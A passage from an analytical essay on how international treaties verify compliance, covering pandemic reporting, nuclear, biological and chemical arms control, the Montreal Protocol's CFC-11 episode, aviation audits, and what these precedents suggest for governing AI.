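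Elected governments have bureaucracies too, but their stronger motive to conceal bad news is fear of voters and markets. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 25 November 2021. Britain banned flights from the country the next day, and other governments soon did the same. South Africa would have kept its tourists for longer if the variant had not been announced.

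Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a country 2 billion dollars in lost trade, while hiding it costs 10 billion if others find out and nothing if they don't. A government that cares only about money will report the outbreak if the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. Neumayer and Plümper argue that democracies and autocracies both want to look successful, but that democracies have fewer opportunities to falsify figures and are more likely to be caught. Foreign monitoring can raise the risk of exposure for autocracies as well. Another remedy is to reward countries for reporting. In this example, giving them vaccines worth 1 billion dollars would lower the threshold to 10 per cent.

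### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members are trying to create such a reward. In May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement but postponed its most contested part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is finished, and then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

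Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) missed their first deadline in May 2026. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that at the meeting that began on 2 November, the African countries wanted to keep samples and data in national or regional hands and release them only to manufacturers that sign a contract to share the benefits. Pakistan said that countries would share confidently "when they can see what comes back". On 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

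The main division is between rich and poor countries, since India and Indonesia, which hold contested elections, are on the same side as autocracies such as Algeria and Egypt. On 12 October the UN General Assembly voted 153 to three to adopt a non-binding declaration supporting the agreement. Argentina, Israel and the United States cast the three votes against, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026), and all three elect their governments.

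Some countries may not wait for the annex. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* warns that separate deals between the United States and some African countries could let critical data bypass the WHO system. These deals might get warnings to the United States faster but leave other governments without them.

### The United States leaves the WHO

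Donald Trump first gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave WHO. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, and Trump restarted it on the first day of his second term. The US government says it took effect on 22 January 2026. *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, a fact sheet from the US health department (HHS), cites WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its lack of independence as reasons. WHO did repeat misleading Chinese statements, but it had no power to investigate for itself, and the US withdrawal does not change that.

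The United States had been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. WHO cut its planned base budget by 21 per cent and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. These cuts make it harder for WHO to help poor countries detect outbreaks, whatever their form of government.

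Whether the United States has legally left WHO is disputed. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after a year's notice if it had paid its dues. It still owes about $280 million according to Health Policy Watch, or at least $133 million according to the legal journal Just Security. In May 2026, a committee of WHO's members agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt remains unpaid, which implies that they still regard the United States as a member. In an earlier case, seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, but WHO listed them as inactive and later let them return for a fraction of what they owed.

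## Control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

WHO can question a government about an outbreak but cannot search its laboratories without permission. Governments negotiating over weapons usually want stronger checks, because a rival that cheats undetected could threaten their survival. These governments have also had to negotiate with their worst enemies. The main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all needed Moscow's agreement, but they require very different levels of inspection.

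### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors alone could not keep nuclear energy peaceful, because the same plants can supply both reactors and bombs. The committee proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any national enrichment plant would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions.

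Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, added that violators must face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs before discussing controls, and he insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

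Each side had good reason to reject the other's order of steps. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme and open its territory while the United States was still armed, and Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether Stalin was building a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports two explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

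The voting rule made this worse because most UN members sided with the United States in 1946, so Stalin could expect to lose any majority vote on punishment. A more open Soviet government might have feared inspectors less, but any government so far behind in the technology would probably have objected to the plan.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

By the late 1960s the two superpowers could destroy each other, and neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 became possible only because of this shared interest.

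The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. Every member also promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, which matters mostly for the five. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

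The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. They work much like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material, inspectors count and measure it, and cameras and seals watch it between visits. For each plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480 should have 120 left. If inspectors find only 112, 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect such a loss within about a month. In the model of cheating and discovery, detection that fast would deter almost any state.

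The audit has two weaknesses. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors also can't audit material that a state never declared.

### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

Saddam Hussein's Iraq exploited the second weakness. It had belonged to the NPT since the treaty took effect, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha. In the 1980s Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings, some of them on the same site. Inspectors discovered the full extent of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and test dust for traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have accepted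 it, but it is voluntary.

Other rulers may have learned from Iraq's later history that disarming does not make them safe. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had, days after the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then gave them up voluntarily. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, took the country into the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors reviewed years of operating records and found no sign that any weapon remained. Most South Africans could not vote until 1994, so free elections did not cause the disarmament. Cuban troops had left Angola and the Soviet threat had faded, which removed the main reason for having the bombs. De Klerk's government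 may also have wanted to keep them from a future government led by the black majority.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declarations until 1992. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors from an American-led group. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly began working on uranium enrichment. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

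Safeguards quickly exposed North Korea's false declaration of its nuclear material, but other states could not agree on a response that would stop its weapons programme. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

### The Iran deal and the war on Iran

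Iran holds elections, but unelected clerics vet the candidates and have the final say, so it counts as an autocracy here. It hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. In 2015 it made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent (a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent), and accept unusually close monitoring. In return the others would lift sanctions.

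The deal included a version of Baruch's rule against vetoes. If a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits in the nuclear deal, but Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions. The elected government abandoned the deal while the autocracy was complying with it. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions in 2025 over the objections of Russia and China, which could not veto the move.

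Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign in June 2025. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing on the day of the planned inspection, and the United States joined later. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, which violates its safeguards agreement. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a second American and Israeli campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, hit nuclear facilities again.

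In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end the war. The draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two governments have not reached a permanent settlement. Iran rejected a Qatari proposal in late October. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

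The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025, but it also left inspectors unable to locate the uranium. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the highly enriched stock remains unaccounted for and that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Members of Iran's parliament have debated leaving the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Leaving would also end Iran's legal duty to let inspectors in.

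### New START and the 2026 review conference

The five nuclear-weapon states have done less than the NPT's other members hoped. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The US Senate approved the treaty, it lasted through Donald Trump's first term, and Joe Biden extended it in 2021. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would respect the limits.

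New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep to the limits while they negotiated, and his administration wants an agreement that includes China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations have followed. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their countries have been in a similar dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, and it has produced no cuts.

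The NPT's members usually meet every five years to review it, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. In May 2026 they failed to agree on one for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its facilities. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia in 2022, so both democracies and autocracies have used the consensus rule to block a final document.

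Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that NPT review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. A failed conference leaves the treaty's obligations in force, but three failures make it harder to persuade other states that the nuclear powers take their own obligations seriously.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them partly because they doubted that biological weapons were militarily useful. The United States had already abandoned its own biological weapons in 1969.

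Auditing would also work badly for germs. Unlike plutonium, a few grams of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, in the same tanks a company might use to make vaccines. A state can therefore destroy its stockpile before an inspection and replace it afterwards.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme while the ban took effect. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, so American openness evidently did little to reassure them.

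In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. American and Russian researchers who investigated in the early 1990s mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow zone that was downwind of the laboratory on a single day, and animals had died farther along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

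Western governments had no reliable account of the whole programme until 1989, 14 years after the convention entered into force, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In the model, a delay this long makes cheating worthwhile unless a leader faces an enormous penalty at home, and Soviet leaders had approved the programme themselves. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first elected president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. But Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to the visits it agreed with Britain and the United States that year.

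From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would provide for declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. American drug companies had also lobbied against intrusive visits. The objection about catching cheats is serious, because laboratories can easily hide their work, but the European Union still considered the protocol worth having.

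Two months later, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could make germs. The government called this defensive research, which the treaty permits. The case showed that a free press can expose such work even when a democratic government keeps it secret.

### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. Members must declare their chemical weapons, the factories that made them and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watch weapons being destroyed and visit civilian plants. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A 1998 American law weakened this power,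 which the United States had helped to negotiate, by letting the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds.

Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed all of it by July 2023. Russia and the United States had by far the largest stocks, and both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Democracy contributed to the American delay, because people living near the depots objected to incineration and Congress made the army find other methods at two sites. The American process was open, and few suspected the United States of using the delay to keep its weapons.

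Destroying declared stocks does not prove that a country has none left. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. Russia helped arrange a deal under which Bashar al-Assad's government handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the government kept some back. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found that the government had used sarin again in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of that investigation later that year.

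The OPCW could go further than the Security Council because none of its members has a veto. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, against Russian opposition, to let the OPCW's own investigators name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, but neither step made Assad reveal his remaining weapons.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Inspectors and the new authorities then found a cache of chemical weapons that he had never declared, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026 and has since confirmed that Syria destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. A change of ruler was enough to open the sites, even though the new government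 took power by force rather than through free elections.

### Regime type, verification or great-power interests

| Case | Members' regime types | Verification | Violation or exit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT: Iraq | Nearly all states; Iraq personalist | Declared sites only | Secret enrichment in the 1980s | Intrusive inspections after a war over Kuwait |
| NPT: South Africa | Nearly all states; white-minority rule until 1994 | Full access to records | None known after joining | None needed |
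| NPT: North Korea | Nearly all states; North Korea personalist | Inspections from 1992 | False declaration; left in 2003 | Aid, then sanctions |
| Iran deal | Four democracies, three autocracies | Very close monitoring | US left in 2018; Iran exceeded limits from 2019 | Sanctions, then bombing |
| New START | One democracy, one autocracy | Inspections until 2020 | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 | US stopped sharing data; no new treaty |
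| Biological convention: Soviet Union | Nearly all states; Soviet Union single-party | None | Large secret programme | Diplomatic protests |
| Chemical convention: Syria | Nearly all states; Syria personalist | Declarations and inspections | Kept and used weapons | Air strikes, lost vote |

Autocracies seem more likely to cheat in secret. The IAEA's board has formally found six countries in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six were autocracies when they broke the rules, and Romania's new government reported its predecessor's violation after the 1989 revolution. Perhaps six in ten countries were autocracies in those decades. If regime type made no difference, the chance that all six violators would be autocracies would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent.

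But many democracies, such as Germany and Japan, have had less reason to cheat because American nuclear weapons protect them. The IAEA's board may also treat them more gently. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and the board expressed concern but did not declare a breach. India and Israel, the two democracies that most wanted the bomb, never joined the NPT, so their weapons programs did not breach it.

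The Soviet Union offers a better test of verification because the same regime was bound by one treaty with inspections and another without them. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and let American inspectors check. At the same time, it was running Biopreparat in violation of a treaty that had no inspectors. According to the US government, Russia later tested a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, but after the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Missiles are also much easier to count than germs, so the type of weapon explains part of the difference in compliance.

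Great-power interests best explain the response to violations. Iraq faced intrusive inspections because it had invaded Kuwait and lost, while Russia protected Syria. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2008 the United States, which wanted a partner against China, persuaded other suppliers to exempt India from their restrictions on nuclear trade. Great-power interests also affect which treaties get inspectors, as the rejection of the biological protocol showed.

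Verification therefore seems to matter more than regime type for whether a violation stays hidden, and the great powers' interests matter more than either for what happens next. There are too few cases to establish how large each effect is. Iraq, North Korea and Syria all had personalist rulers and powerful enemies, so they don't show which of the two led those rulers to cheat. The table also omits undiscovered violations, which are probably most common where verification is weakest.

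### Nuclear history as a model for AI

People who propose international rules for AI often look to this history, and some want an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collected the main criticisms of the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead the development of AI, which was never true of nuclear weapons. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, but the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

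The most serious problem is probably that AI is hard to inspect. Developers store a trained model as a file of numbers called weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original. An audit that compares opening and closing stocks would find nothing missing. AI resembles germs more than plutonium in this respect, so the discouraging record of the biological convention is a closer precedent than the NPT.

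Some researchers therefore propose monitoring the specialised chips needed to train advanced models. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, monitoring them could make verification about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, because chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them and controls on chips do little once someone has released a model's weights.

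Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning against proposals that would lock in one country's lead, and it shows that governments have seriously considered giving up control of a decisive technology. This defence is reasonable, but the review left out works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations for AI, so it may underrepresent people who think the comparison is of little use.

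A more basic limit, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, is that the early nuclear age happened only once. Nobody can test whether the 1946 plan could have worked if Stalin had been less suspicious or if the United States had offered to disarm first.

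## Ozone, aviation, internet and gene-editing rules in practice

Governments treat nuclear and chemical weapons as matters of survival and keep the main decisions to themselves. They have been more willing to leave decisions about refrigerants, airliners and internet addresses to specialists. Both autocracies and democracies take part in these arrangements, so the results help to show when states with very different political systems will follow rules that experts write.

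### How the Montreal Protocol works

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol at first limited only some CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) and let developing countries increase their use of these chemicals for a time, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). It now has 198 parties, including every country in the world.

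The United States had reason to act whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if nobody else took part, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, was also well placed to sell the substitutes. If American producers had to face limits, they wanted their foreign rivals to face them too. The negotiators also accommodated the Soviet planned economy with a clause that let countries add the output of factories already under construction if national legislation had provided for them before 1987.

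Three standing expert panels advise the parties on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and costs. The scientific panel publishes a full assessment every four years, and the International Ozone Commission expected the next one at the end of 2026 (*World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). The technology panel tells governments which uses of a chemical already have substitutes and what switching would cost. Many of its members come from the industries concerned, because few other people have the expertise to redesign products such as refrigerators. This creates a risk of bias, and in 2025 Kuwait warned about conflicts of interest in the panel's work on funding.

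The panels can only advise, but governments can turn their advice into binding rules unusually fast. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties can tighten the limits on a substance the treaty already lists by making an "adjustment". If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, without ratification. The original text required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 required them to end production and consumption completely by 1996, except for essential uses and some supply for developing countries.

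Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier refrigerants. HFCs do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. Nine years later, 29 of the 198 parties had not ratified the amendment.

Adjustments make the accountability problem acute, because a parliament that ratified the treaty once may find its country bound by stricter limits it never approved. In practice the parties have made adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows what a powerful country would do if others outvoted it. In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to treat another kind of decision by the parties, about exemptions for a pesticide, as enforceable American law, partly because that would have let an international body make law for the United States.

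### Payments and trade limits

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out at first, because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

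The Fund is now under some strain. The technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reported that the parties agreed on $695 million in Kigali in November 2026. Nearly half of that is carried over from earlier years. The total is 41 to 57 per cent of the panel's estimate, so the experts' influence over the budget has limits.

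States that stayed outside the treaty faced trade bans. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The treaty also provided for bans on products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer countries to trade these goods with, which made joining more attractive. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same limits as members.

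The parties are gentler with members that fall behind. An implementation committee asks for an explanation and a plan, and may recommend help. Russia, which had contested elections and a collapsing economy at the time, could not end CFC production by 1996. Foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories by the end of 2000. By 31 October 2025, 194 parties had reported their data for the previous year and four had not. One of the four was Iceland, a long-established democracy, so late reporting is weak evidence of a country's regime type.

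Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Much of the phase-out took place under an autocracy. In Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026), a Chinese vice minister said the country had phased out about 720,000 tonnes, more than half the total for all developing countries. This is the government's own figure, and an episode that began in 2013 is a reason to want outside measurements as well.

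### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010, and countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink every year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012.

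Researchers concluded from several kinds of evidence that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The gas's concentration in the air had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then fell only half as fast. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with industrial gases that the wind carries from eastern Asia. Changes in atmospheric circulation could account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions, but not all of it. Old foam would have had to leak at twice its earlier rate to be the source, which seemed improbable.

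Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan helped to locate the source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. When the concentration at either station jumped, scientists could use weather records to work out where the air had come from. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no station near enough.

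Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces using CFC-11 to make foam, according to the agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*. Industry experts said that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better, Climate Home News reported in *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. The same article mentions a 2016 government document showing that authorities in Shandong already knew of large-scale illegal activity.

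China's government announced zero tolerance and inspected factories across the country. A court later jailed the head of an insulation company and fined the company 700,000 yuan (about $98,000), according to Cooling Post's *Jail for company boss in first Chinese CFC11 case*. Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) is the source for the global figures below, and the figures for eastern China come from the Korean and Japanese stations.

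| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | Emissions from eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,000 |
| Peak years (2014–2018 globally, 2014–2017 in eastern China) | 69,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

In NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, Montzka says the protocol "appears to have passed" a major test. But most of the new CFC-11 is still inside foam and will leak out for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that illegal production added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the amount held in foam.

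### What CFC-11 shows about an autocracy under outside measurement

The episode is good evidence that an autocracy can correct a violation without becoming more democratic. China had no free press to pursue the story and no opposition to embarrass the government, yet emissions fell below their earlier level within about a year of publication. Foreign scientists and campaigners investigated and publicized the violation, as domestic journalists and courts might otherwise have done.

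But the central government seems to have had little to lose by correcting it. The profits went to small foam companies, and nothing suggests that leaders in Beijing had ordered the production. It was a failure to police companies, unlike the secret weapons programmes that rulers had approved. Democracies have had similar failures. In the mid-1990s, American customs officials in Miami ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value.

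Exposing the CFC-11 production may also have done less to end it than is usually assumed. Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China declined one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already falling in 2017, before the discovery became public. Chinese inspectors found little production relative to the emissions scientists had measured. They may have arrived after most of it had stopped, or missed it.

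Officials in Shandong knew about the problem well before foreigners did, as local authorities had in the SARS and COVID-19 outbreaks. Outside measurements revealed it without relying on local reports, but the findings were published about five years after emissions first rose. Faster detection would have prevented much of the gas from being used in foam.

The newer case of HFC-23 is less encouraging. This very strong greenhouse gas forms as a by-product when factories make another refrigerant, and the Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable. Atmospheric measurements imply that the world emits 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year more than reports and estimates from industry can explain. At the parties' meeting in 2025, one delegation wanted the experts to give more detail about the discrepancy in eastern China that began around 2015. Other delegations objected to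 naming a region, and the final decision left it out, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. In November 2026 the parties only encouraged countries to share such data voluntarily, and could not agree on new monitoring stations.

Nobody has established where all the HFC-23 comes from, so the gap does not prove that China broke the rules. But it shows how much a treaty body that works by consensus can slow an investigation. The stations that detected CFC-11 did not need China's permission. The problem is well known, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting* (2025) notes that the parties' own reviews after CFC-11 found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions.

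Most countries seem to be carrying out the Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. These figures rely on national reports, and the dispute over HFC-23 is about whether such reports are accurate.

### Aviation standards and audits

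States rely on common aviation standards and on inspecting one another's regulators, because scientists cannot detect poor pilot training by sampling the atmosphere, as they can ozone-depleting chemicals. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. Its Air Navigation Commission, made up of 19 specialists nominated by member states, oversees the drafting of technical standards on matters such as runway markings and pilots' licences. A council of 36 elected states adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all member states object.

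A country can still apply different rules over its own territory if it tells ICAO how they differ. But other states have to recognise its licences and aircraft certificates only if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards, so a country with a weak regulator can lose access to foreign airports. Airlines usually push their governments to comply because they want the routes and because insurers and leasing companies also care about safety.

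Since 1999 ICAO has audited national regulators, with each state's agreement. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a proper system for licensing airlines. If they find a serious problem that the state doesn't fix quickly, ICAO publishes a warning. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can act on what it publishes. The United States also assesses foreign regulators itself, and the European Union keeps a list of airlines it has banned.

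This pressure has worked on both a military junta in Thailand and an elected government in India. By the time ICAO published a warning about Thailand in June 2015, several Asian countries had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines. The junta overhauled the regulator and reissued the airlines' licences, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. In January 2014 the United States downgraded India's safety rating, which stopped Indian airlines from adding American routes. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. Both governments badly wanted foreign passengers, which probably mattered more than whether voters could remove the government.

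### The MH17 ruling

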